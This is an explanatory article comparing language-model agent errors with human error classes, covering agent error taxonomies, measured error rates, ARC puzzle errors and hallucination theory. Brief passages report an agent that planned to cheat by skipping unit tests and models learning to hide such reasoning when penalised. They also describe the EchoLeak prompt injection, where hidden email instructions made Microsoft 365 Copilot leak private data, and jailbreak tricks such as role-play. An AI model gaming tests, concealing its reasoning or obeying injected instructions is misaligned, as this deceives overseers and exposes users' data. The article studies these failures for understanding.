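# Errors in language-model agents and in people: kinds, detection and recovery

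## What is an error, and what kinds do people make?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to pursue a goal over several steps by calling tools or operating software and reading the results. Agents write code, search the web, fill in forms and buy things, and they sometimes make errors. Researchers often describe these errors in terms borrowed from the study of human error, which psychologists and engineers developed in the 1970s and 1980s, largely out of concern about accidents in nuclear plants and other hazardous industries. Much of the vocabulary comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, and Jens Rasmussen, who worked at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark.

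### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip from London to Lisbon, leaving on 14 May and returning on 17 May, with a hotel near the conference centre, free cancellation on everything and a total cost of no more than £600. That request is the goal. The model first writes some reasoning, perhaps a short plan to book the flight before the hotel. Then it writes an action, here a request to a flight-search tool with two airports and two dates. The model only produces text, so the code around it, which developers call scaffolding, passes the request to the tool and returns the result as text. This result, a list of flights with times and prices, is the observation. The model reads it together with what came before, then writes more reasoning and another action. This repeats until the model writes a closing message to the user. The trace is the ordered record of all the reasoning,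 actions and observations in one run.

At each turn the model works from what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, and from the text in its context window, which has a maximum length. The user's request, the list of flights and the hotel's terms all take up room in the window. If the words "free cancellation" have dropped out by the time the agent turns to the hotel booking, the model can't refer to them unless a note of them is saved elsewhere.

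Some wrong steps have causes outside the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding does not show it all the error messages.

### Error and failure

An error is any step or belief that departs from what the task requires. A failure occurs when the task as a whole is not done as required. If the agent enters 15 May in the flight search by mistake, sees the wrong date at the top of the results and searches again, it has made an error but has not failed the task. The task can also fail without any error by the agent, for example because the airline cancels the flight.

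Reason's 1990 book *Human Error* defines an error as an occasion on which a planned sequence of mental or physical activities does not reach its intended outcome, and the failure is not due to chance. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course reproduces this wording. The clause about chance excludes failures such as a cancelled flight. An error need not make the whole task fail, because a planned sequence can be as short as entering a date. An agent that enters the wrong date when booking a trip has made an error even if the trip still works out.

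Most errors do no harm. Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, observes that nobody notices many of them, not even the person who made them, and that the damage an error does depends far more on circumstances than on psychology. Someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster feels a little foolish. An operator at Chernobyl in 1986 made the same ordinary kind of slip, and it was one of the necessary conditions of the explosion, though it could not have caused it alone. Reason complains that managers, journalists and lawyers wrongly assume that a terrible result must come from a terrible blunder.

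A bad plan can also succeed by luck. If an agent books a hotel without checking its location, and the hotel happens to be next door to the conference centre, the agent has still made an error, but inspecting the finished booking would not reveal it. The distinction between error and harm also applies in medicine. According to *Overview of medical errors and adverse events*, an error may or may not injure a patient, and some injuries from treatment involve no error.

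Reason calls harmless errors "free lessons". In industry they are hard to learn from, because minor excursions beyond safe limits are common but come with little information about their causes, while investigators write up the rare disasters at length. Harmless errors by agents are easier to learn from, because a trace records them in the same detail as disastrous ones, if somebody keeps it. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

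### Reason's classes: slip, lapse, mistake, violation

James Reason classifies errors by intention. If the person did not mean to act, the movement was involuntary and Reason does not count it as an error. If they meant to act but their actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If the actions went as planned but missed the goal, the plan was usually at fault, and the error is a mistake. Violations, which he covers in his next chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, are usually deliberate departures from a rule by people who do not want the harm that may follow.

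| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The intention is right and the action departs from it | A physician writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 |
| Lapse | A step or an intention drops out of memory | A nurse gives a dose late |
| Rule-based mistake | The person misapplies a good rule, applies a bad one, or fails to apply a good one | A physician uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble |
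| Knowledge-based mistake | The person has no rule for the situation and works out a wrong answer | A junior doctor does not realise that kidney patients need an adjusted dose |
| Violation | The person knowingly breaks a rule | A railway shunter stands between moving wagons to couple them |

The same late dose could be a lapse, a slip, a mistake or a violation, depending on the nurse's intention and the mental process that led to the act. If she forgot, it was a lapse. If she misread the time on the chart, it was a slip. If she believed that timing doesn't matter for this drug, it was a mistake. If she knew the rule but decided to finish something else first, it was a violation.

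*Understanding adverse events* (Reason, 1995) treats errors as problems of handling information and violations as problems of motivation, so the two need different remedies. For example, British Rail's rule book forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed one set towards another, but some couplings were too short to connect unless the buffers were momentarily compressed. In those cases shunters had to break the rule to do the job, and a memory aid would not have helped.

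Many slips follow a pattern. Reason estimates that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are "strong habit intrusions", in which a familiar routine takes over from the intended action. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker and hit a low railway bridge, killing six people. A nurse in *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital* described a less serious slip, in which she gave a patient co-codamol although he had just changed to codeine, because she was busy and he had been on co-codamol since he arrived. Nurses in that study described 13 slips, four knowledge-based mistakes and one rule-based mistake. These numbers are small, and the nurses could only describe errors that had been discovered.

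Reason proposes that one principle underlies nearly all of these errors. When inattention, forgetting or missing knowledge leaves an action under-specified, the mind defaults to a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. A children's game relies on this tendency. After a series of questions with the answers oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, most people asked to name the white of an egg wrongly answer "yolk".

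### Rasmussen's levels: skill, rule, knowledge

Reason began from intention, whereas Rasmussen (1983), in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, asked what controls a person's behaviour from moment to moment, whether or not it goes wrong. He distinguished three levels of control.

Skill-based behaviour runs as a smooth, automatic pattern once a person has formed an intention. Cyclists, for example, do not attend to their separate movements and cannot describe how they control them.

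At the rule-based level, a person follows a stored procedure that puts such routines in order. They may have worked it out from experience or learned it from somebody else, as a cook learns a recipe, and they can usually describe it. The goal often stays implicit because the situation triggers a rule that has worked before.

People need knowledge-based behaviour when no rule fits the situation. They have to state the goal, think of possible plans and test them, either by trial and error or against a mental model of how the system works. Rasmussen illustrates the difficulty of getting to this level with testimony to Congress from operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. The operators kept looking for a rule when they needed to reason about the reactor. One had read a high gauge as a sign of too much coolant, because that was the interpretation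 given in the emergency procedure. Another said that they were still trying to work out which procedure to follow, when nobody had written one for what was happening.

Reason later joined the two schemes in what he called the generic error-modelling system. *OntoPret* (Ellis, Severyn and colleagues, 2025) summarises the system as placing slips and lapses at the skill-based level, mistakes at the rule-based and knowledge-based levels, and violations in a separate category because they are intentional. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead groups lapses with mistakes as errors of planning, whereas Reason counts a lapse as a failure to store or carry out a plan that may have been good. Rasmussen says that the boundary between the skill-based and rule-based levels depends on the person's training and attention, so the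 same act can be at different levels in a novice and an expert.

A more basic objection is that classifying errors by what happened in one person's head draws attention away from the surroundings. Reason largely agrees, holding that the situation matters at least as much as the psychology. He reports that nearly 70 per cent of human performance problems in the nuclear industry could be traced to bad procedures. For agents, Ezell and colleagues accordingly look at training, scaffolding, tools and the wording of the task before the agent's own errors. For example, if an agent books the wrong ticket because a flight-search tool silently swapped day and month, the tool's fault is the most useful thing to know about the error.

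### Ascribing an intention to a model

To apply Reason's classes to an agent, we have to identify what it intended, and the best candidate in the record is the plan the model wrote down. Suppose an agent books a flight for 15 May when the user asked for 14 May. If the written plan is to search for the 14th but the tool call has the 15th, the error looks like a slip. If the model reasoned that the 15th would do because the conference opens on the 16th, and the call matches, it looks like a mistake. If the user's dates appear early in the trace but drop out of the later reasoning, that suggests a lapse. If the agent acknowledges the user's date but takes a cheaper flight a day later anyway, that suggests a violation. A trace may also contain the call with no reasoning about dates, and then Reason's questions can't be answered.

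All of this assumes that the written plan influenced the action. It can do so, because the model produces the call from text that includes the plan. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation of an OpenAI agent whose reasoning showed a strategy of cheating by skipping unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works. But the action does not have to follow from the plan. The same paper, drawing on 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, warns that written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced the answer. It also cites a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that training can make this worse, because models penalised for reasoning about cheating may learn to hide the bad behaviour. The 2023 work shows that written reasoning and the actual process can differ, but it concerns models several generations old, so testers have to measure how much they differ in a given current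 agent.

People's accounts of their own intentions are not fully reliable either. Rasmussen's bicycle rider cannot explain how he balances, and the nurse reconstructed her state of mind after the event. An agent's plan at least comes before the act. But nobody doubts that the nurse had an intention, whereas it is in question whether a model has one at all.

A developer would presumably fix an error differently from a violation. EchoLeak was a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private information. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public record whether Copilot had failed to separate the hidden commands from the user's requests, which would be an error, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway, which would be closer to a violation.

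They avoid claims about minds by treating an agent's "cognitive errors" as observable flaws in its output or behaviour, which suggest hypotheses about causes without implying a human-like mental state. Reason's terms can be used in the same way. A "slip" is then an action that departs from the plan written in the trace, and a "mistake" is an action that follows the written plan when the plan itself is wrong. Both terms describe only the record, so finding out what happened inside the model requires further evidence.

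### Onset, detection, diagnosis, repair

In *The detection of errors*, a chapter of *Human Error*, Reason argues that because nobody can guarantee to eliminate errors, people must find better ways of limiting their consequences. Xiao and colleagues list three stages of recovery: detection, indication and correction. For agents, it helps to count four stages: making the error, discovering that something is wrong, discovering what is wrong, and correcting it.

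Onset is the moment the wrong step or belief enters the run. For example, the agent enters the wrong date, 15 May, into a flight search, and the search returns an ordinary list of flights.

Detection is noticing that an error has occurred, even if its location or cause is unknown. For example, an agent might notice that the hotel search returned a price for two nights when the user's dates imply three. Detection requires something to compare the action with. After a slip, this can be the plan, which is correct and visibly differs from the action. After a mistake, the action matches the plan, so the discrepancy must come from elsewhere, such as a later observation or a complaint from the user. People use many such cues, which *Detection of Everyday Errors* classifies using a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes.

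Diagnosis is finding which step went wrong, and why. A hotel booking of two nights instead of three could come from an error in the flight date, an error in the hotel date, or an overnight flight that does land on the 15th. Missing steps are especially hard to diagnose. Reason points out that a person can leave an action out of the plan, forget it while waiting to do it, skip it during execution, or overlook its absence when checking. He thinks omissions are probably the most common type of error because they can happen in so many ways. If an agent finishes without booking a hotel, its user has to consider the same possibilities.

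Repair means putting things right. Before payment, this may take only a new search. After payment, the agent has to cancel and rebook, and the cost depends on whether it followed the user's condition about free cancellation. The agent can sometimes repair an error without diagnosing it, by discarding everything and starting again. It can also wrongly conclude that the hotel was the problem and settle on two nights to match the flight, which makes the booking consistent but leaves the traveller arriving a day late.

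## Do agents make the same kinds of error as people?

James Reason sorted human errors by what the person intended. Most researchers who study agents sort errors by where in the work they appear, because they can see that directly in a trace. The two classifications overlap, but many agent errors could fit more than one class of human error, and a few fit none.

### How researchers classify agent errors

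Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 benchmark, taxonomy and audit papers from 2023 to 2026. They listed every category of error the papers named, more than sixty in all, and merged overlapping ones into six clusters. Four clusters cover errors in calling tools, planning under several constraints, keeping track over a long run, and coordinating with other agents. A fifth covers safety and security, for example when an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page. The sixth, benchmark validity, covers faults in the tests, such as weak checks or leaked solutions, rather than errors by agents. They describe their review as narrative rather than systematic, and accept that another team might group the errors differently.

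The most detailed categories are for errors in tool calls. ToolScan, a 2024 study in the review, distinguishes seven: too few calls, redundant calls, invented function names, badly formatted output, and wrong values, names or types for the arguments (the details an agent supplies with a call, such as a date).

Ezell and colleagues instead use categories from cognitive science, classifying errors by which function failed: observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution. Their example is a coding agent that has to add payments to a website. If it overlooks existing code and plans a duplicate, that is an observation error. If it doesn't realise that a subscription means billing the customer repeatedly, that is an error of understanding. Building its own form for card details when the payment company supplies a safer one is a decision-making error, and leaving out error-handling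 code is an execution error.

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied groups of cooperating agents that used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. From 150 traces they built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure modes in three categories. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the categories as system design issues, such as an agent violating its role or a missing stopping condition; misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's input; and missing or incorrect verification of results. Annotators agreed closely when applying the taxonomy, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). By a count that Albayaydh and colleagues cite, system design accounted for about 42 per cent of the problems, misalignment for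 37 per cent and verification for the rest.

MAST's failure modes also appear in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification, in which an agent approves wrong output, appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 per cent. A run can therefore succeed despite containing one of these modes, so the modes are errors but not necessarily failures.

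Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, derived their error categories from traces of agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. The agents ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Language models wrote an explanation of each error without a list of categories to choose from, and the researchers grouped the 4,631 resulting keywords into 18 types. The types fall into six families: handling constraints, searching, grounding claims in evidence, matching facts to the right entity, processing information, and controlling the process. For example, an agent made an entity error when it used the year the winner of a snooker match turned professional to satisfy a condition about the loser.

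### Matching them to slips, lapses and mistakes

The table sets some of these categories beside Reason's classes. The matches are inferences from the definitions, not experimental findings.

| Agent error | Who describes it | Nearest human class |
|---|---|---|
| The action does not match the written reasoning | Cemri and colleagues | Slip |
| A tool call has a wrong argument value | Albayaydh and colleagues | Slip or mistake, depending on the plan |
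| The agent loses the conversation history | Cemri and colleagues | Lapse |
| The agent omits the check of a constraint | Wang and colleagues | Lapse, mistake or violation |
| The agent misreads the meaning of a constraint | Wang and colleagues | Mistake |
| The agent does not grasp why an input matters | Ezell and colleagues | Mistake |
| The agent disobeys the task specification | Cemri and colleagues | Any of the four |
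| The agent invents the name of a function | Albayaydh and colleagues | No clear match |
| The agent withholds information from another agent | Cemri and colleagues | None, because Reason's classes concern one person |

Whether an agent's error is a slip or a mistake depends largely on its plan. ToolScan gives a wrong date in a flight search the same label whether the agent slipped when it wrote the call or already had the wrong date in its plan. The coding agent that overlooks existing code plans a duplicate and then writes it as planned. Reason would presumably call that a mistake, although it began with an oversight.

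Lapses fit poorly for a different reason. A person forgets something in their own memory, but an agent's working memory during a run is largely text that software passes to the model, so the software can cause what looks like forgetting. *LumiMAS* (2025), a paper on monitoring groups of agents, defines MAST's "conversation reset" as a dialogue that restarts and loses its context. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) treats lost history, conversation reset and repeated steps as errors that require a shared process and do not arise when each agent holds its own context. This seems too strong for repeated steps, because the security study in the next part found that agents working alone also repeat them.

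Mistakes are easier to find in a trace, but none of the agent taxonomies separates rule-based mistakes from knowledge-based mistakes. A trace can show that an agent chose a bad plan, but not whether the model recalled a stored rule or worked the plan out.

Some researchers call an invented function name a "functional hallucination", because the model produces a plausible but wrong action, whereas an ordinary hallucination is a false statement. People make a similar error when they misremember the names of commands. Human teams also withhold information. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that the failures of agent groups often mirror those of human teams but can be more common. People could therefore make most of the errors on the lists, but the lists don't establish how often, or in what situations, people and agents make each one.

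### Error rates in a security task

In *Taxi*, a technical report on software for analysing large numbers of traces, Dar (2026) counted errors step by step. Four agents decided whether each of the same 2,737 warnings from automatic code scanners pointed to a real vulnerability or was a false alarm. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with the same scaffolding, the same tools for reading and searching code, and a limit of 20 steps. Altogether they took 87,140 steps.

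Dar sampled 11,760 of these steps and had a decision model score each one for a local error. A decision model answers a set question with probabilities rather than text. For each step, the model received the earlier tool calls and their outputs, the step's result, and the agent's next piece of reasoning, with file names and programming languages masked. The software then sorted the 594 highest-scoring steps into 28 categories in four families.

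| Local errors per 1,000 steps | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool arguments, such as a file path that does not exist | 8.7 | 19.3 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Making an identical call again, although the first had failed or had already returned the answer | 2.6 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Drawing a conclusion from a failed or empty search | 0.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
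| Inefficient investigation, such as very general searches | 16.8 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 27.0 |

The columns add up to about 28 errors per 1,000 steps for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 48 for Gemini 3 Pro and 56 for DeepSeek R1. These are lower bounds, because Dar categorised only the top-scoring 5 per cent of the sample. That was 594 of 11,760 steps, so the average across the sample could not exceed about 51 per 1,000, however many errors the agents made. The differences between models are more informative. For instance, the newer Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong tool arguments nearly three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

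The families do not line up with the human classes of slip, lapse and mistake. A wrong file path may be a slip, and a repeated call resembles a lapse in which someone forgets they have already done something. Drawing a conclusion from an empty search is a mistake, as when one agent searched for security patterns, found none, and took this as confirmation that the code did not verify integrity. Inefficient searching might not count as an error in a person. Since no people judged the same warnings, the rates can be used only to compare the models with one another. They also depend on the decision model's judgement, and Dar describes this use of decision models as experimental.

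### Are model errors scattered at random?

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (January 2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that model errors differ from human ones mainly in their "weirdness". They say people tend to err at the edges of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often answer "I don't know" to questions about calculus. Schneier and Sanders claim that a language model's errors come "without any clustering around particular topics". A model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, with equal confidence in either case.

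If models' errors are random, many precautions designed for people will work badly on models, because those precautions rely on errors being more likely at certain times or in certain subjects. For example, casinos rotate their dealers because people make more errors when they do one task for too long, and a reviewer who knows that a colleague is weak at calculus checks the calculus.

Schneier and Sanders offer no measurements, and they wrote about the models of early 2025. They also list ways in which models resemble people. Small changes in wording alter a model's answers, as they alter people's answers to opinion polls. Models tend to produce familiar place names such as "America" even when the question is about somewhere more exotic. This looks like the tendency Reason described for people to default to frequent and familiar responses. Some tricks that get models to break their instructions,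 such as pretending to be someone else, also work on people. Other tricks, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of keyboard characters, would not fool a person.

Dar's results count against the claim about topics, at least in code security. All four agents judged only about a quarter of the network security warnings correctly, and did about as badly on one group of front-end warnings. They were almost always right about code that they identified as third-party or not in production use. They also tended to misjudge the same warnings. All four were wrong about 574 of the 2,737, compared with about 120 expected if each agent had erred at its own rate independently of the others.

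Some of those 574 shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. One code repository accounts for 265 of them, and Dar thinks its labels should be rechecked because the code the agents flagged there looks exploitable. Without that repository, the agents still shared 309 errors, compared with about 65 expected by chance.

The evidence on ignorance gives Schneier and Sanders more support. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models tended to invent details missing from a request rather than ask the user for them. Three of Dar's four agents sometimes drew firm conclusions from failed searches. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never did, so this error doesn't seem to be a fixed property of language models.

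### Rebuilding wrong answers as programs

To compare the form of people's and models' errors, researchers need to give both the same problems. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

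In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. People's most common wrong answer is to colour the rightmost shape red instead. This error is far from random, because it follows a rule that fits the first two examples but fails on the third.

The method lets a computer check this kind of interpretation. It starts from a reference program that solves the puzzle, written in a small programming language with 160 operations for handling grids. A language model receives the puzzle, the program and one wrong answer, and proposes changes to a few lines that might make the program produce that answer. It makes 15 proposals for each wrong answer: five with up to two edits, five with up to four and five with up to eight. The researchers then run each edited program and keep it only if its output matches the wrong answer, with a tolerance of two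 cells on larger grids.

The human answers came from an existing collection of attempts by more than 1,700 people. Before the analysis, the researchers removed blank grids, copies of the grids on display, and answers within two cells of the correct one, many of which were probably misplaced clicks. In Reason's terms, they were removing slips, so the comparison mostly covers mistakes, in which someone adopts a wrong rule and applies it as intended.

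The models tested were Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, two open models that write out long reasoning before answering. GPT-OSS-120B was run at high, medium and low reasoning effort, which changes how much of this reasoning it does. People solve 59.9 per cent of these puzzles on a single attempt. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B at high effort did better than people, while GPT-OSS-120B at medium and low effort did worse.

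The method reproduced 49 per cent of the human errors and 51 to 63 per cent of the model errors, depending on the setting. The remaining errors may have needed more edits or followed no coherent rule.

### A shared tendency to oversimplify

In the errors that LeGris and colleagues could rebuild, both people and models tended to use rules simpler than the correct one, as measured by program length. Because the editing procedure can shorten a program but never lengthen it, the researchers also ran it on correct answers as a control. When people had written the reference programs, the programs for human errors were on average 19.1 per cent shorter than the reference, compared with 5.2 per cent for the controls.

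In one puzzle, for example, the solver has to try eight rotations and reflections of a pattern to find the one that matches its surroundings. Some people apparently applied a single fixed reflection. Changing that one step in the reference program made fourteen of its lines unnecessary.

The models showed the same tendency, and it was stronger in the settings that solved fewer puzzles.

| Model and reasoning effort | Puzzles solved | How much shorter error programs were than controls | Errors from choosing the wrong feature |
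|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72.3% | 18.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51.0% | 23.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25.0% | 29.3% | 42.6% |

The three rows for GPT-OSS-120B are the most informative because they differ only in reasoning effort. When the model reasoned less, its wrong rules became simpler. LeGris and colleagues compare this to satisficing, in which people settle for a good enough answer instead of looking for the best one.

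People and models also had the same most common error, which was to apply the right operation based on the wrong feature, such as colouring the rightmost shape when the rule concerns the rarest. This accounted for 45 per cent of the human errors that the method could reconstruct.

About 21 per cent of the rebuilt human errors came from rules that worked for some of the examples but not all, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B. When people's rules worked for only some examples, they fitted the first ones on the screen more often than the last, as if people had stopped checking early. Among the models, only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort showed the same pattern. The pattern in people could also arise because puzzle designers tend to put the simpler examples first.

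Even with the control, the finding about simplicity is limited because the method's edits replace lines and never add any. The method is therefore likely to miss wrong rules that are more elaborate than the correct one, and such errors may be common in the half it couldn't rebuild. The error categories are also approximate. When the researchers planted 148 errors of known types, the whole procedure categorized about three-quarters of them correctly at best.

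### Similar errors on different puzzles

LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors, using the operations that each edited program had gained or lost. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random model error as more model-like than a random human error on the same puzzle. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium and low effort, the classifiers scored between 0.68 and 0.77. For the two settings that beat people, they scored about 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing.

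A low classifier score does not prove that the errors are the same, because the classifiers used simple counts of operations and the test covered only the 56 puzzles on which people and every model setting had made an error that the method could reconstruct. Models added arithmetic in 10 to 16 per cent of their errors, compared with about 5 per cent for people. People more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step, in about 12 per cent of errors compared with 2 to 9 per cent for models. Still, the stronger models' wrong answers were hard to distinguish from human ones by their form.

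But people and models differed in which puzzles they got wrong most often. The researchers ranked all 400 puzzles by how often people solved them, did the same for each model setting, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. The rankings for people and models correlated only weakly, at 0.30 to 0.34, while those for the model settings correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Three of the four settings use the same model, which probably raises the upper figure, but even the lowest correlation between model settings was well above the highest between people and models.

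A model can therefore give the kind of wrong answer a person would give, but on a puzzle that people find easy. Schneier and Sanders seem to be wrong that models' errors are random, because the same puzzles tend to be hard for different models. They may still be right that human experience is a poor guide to where a model will err, which matters when choosing who or what will check its work. The puzzles can't test their claim about ignorance, because the answer is a grid that leaves no way to respond "I don't know".

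Solving puzzles also differs from agent work. The solver has all the information from the start and gives one answer without calling a tool, reading a result or remembering an instruction from fifty steps earlier, so errors in tool calls and lost context can't occur. The models studied are also weaker than the best available, which solve nearly all of these puzzles and so leave few errors to study. To find out whether agents' errors take the same form as people's or occur in the same places, people and current agents would have to do the same long tasks with the same tools.

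## How does hallucination differ from false memory in people?

A language model hallucinates when it states as fact something that is false or unsupported by the available evidence. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

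A person who gets a friend's birthday wrong probably heard the date once and misremembered it, whereas the date may never have appeared in a model's training text. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to the two stages of training rather than to faulty memory. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large collection of text, and post-training then turns the result into a useful assistant.

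### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that imitates its training text well should still produce some kinds of falsehood, even if the text contains none. A model could avoid all falsehoods by answering "I don't know" to everything or by only repeating passages from error-free text, but it would then fail to imitate the full range of the text, which is the aim of pretraining.

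The proof compares writing statements with an easier task, which is sorting them into true and false. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are E plausible falsehoods, the model counts as answering "true" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/E. Then:

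rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (share of test items it gets wrong) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of true statements, and δ (delta) measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

The model can make two kinds of error on the test. If it answers "true" to a tenth of the falsehoods, each of them has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than a tenth of its output. If it answers "false" to a tenth of the true items, then a tenth of the training text lies below the threshold, and in a calibrated model so does a tenth of the output. True statements below the threshold can make up at most V/E of all output, because each has a probability of 1/E or less, so the rest of that tenth must be false. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of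 item makes up only half the test.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. One date is true and 364 are false, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability, 1/365, is just below it, so the model answers "false" to everything and gets half the test wrong. The formula then gives a lower bound: at least 363 in 364 of the model's statements about this birthday will be false, compared with an actual figure of 364 in 365.

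Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would have improved its fit to the text. They cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The theorem therefore applies mainly to models that have only been pretrained. They reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a program that used a table of known answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

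### Facts that appear once

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays do not, so a model cannot work out a birthday that is missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts are missing with a method of Alan Turing's. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be a new species is about 20 per cent. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The facts seen once indicate how many others the model has never seen, and are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

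The exact lower bound is the share of facts seen once, minus 2/E, minus δ, minus a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for a training set of N examples. The correction is about 12 percentage points with a million examples and about 1.5 with a hundred million, so the bound is weak for small training sets.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of this result that left out questions and "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) separates their claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate from their claim that it must do so at roughly the rate at which unseen facts come up. The rate estimate holds only if possible unseen statements far outnumber the training examples.

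Models can also hallucinate when the question contains the information they need. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Models receive text in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which first spells the word out in its reasoning, counts correctly.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

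They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points and the expected score is 4p − 3. A model that is 90 per cent sure expects to gain 0.6 points by answering, and one that is 60 per cent sure expects to lose 0.6. At exactly 75 per cent, answering is worth the same as "I don't know". (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that doesn't fit its formula and would make guessing pay above 67 per cent.)

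The arithmetic is sound and shows which behaviour would score best, but it doesn't show what training does to a model. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which a change in scoring reduced hallucination. The rule also works only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy.

They add that web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than admitting uncertainty when the search finds nothing. Agents often run searches that find nothing.

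### Invented calls and invented results

Agents can hallucinate about the world, as chatbots do, but also about their tools and their own work. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) counts several errors in tool calls as hallucinations: naming a tool that does not exist, choosing the wrong existing tool, and giving an argument the wrong name or value. This definition is broad, because an agent that chooses the wrong existing tool has made an error but hasn't necessarily asserted anything without support.

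*StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by coding agents and found at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9 per cent of them. These calls appeared in 46.6 per cent of failed runs and 32.3 per cent of successful ones, which means many agents succeeded despite the error. Among the affected runs, failed runs averaged 5.3 such calls and successful runs averaged 3.1. This doesn't show that the calls caused the failures, since a struggling agent may make more calls of every kind.

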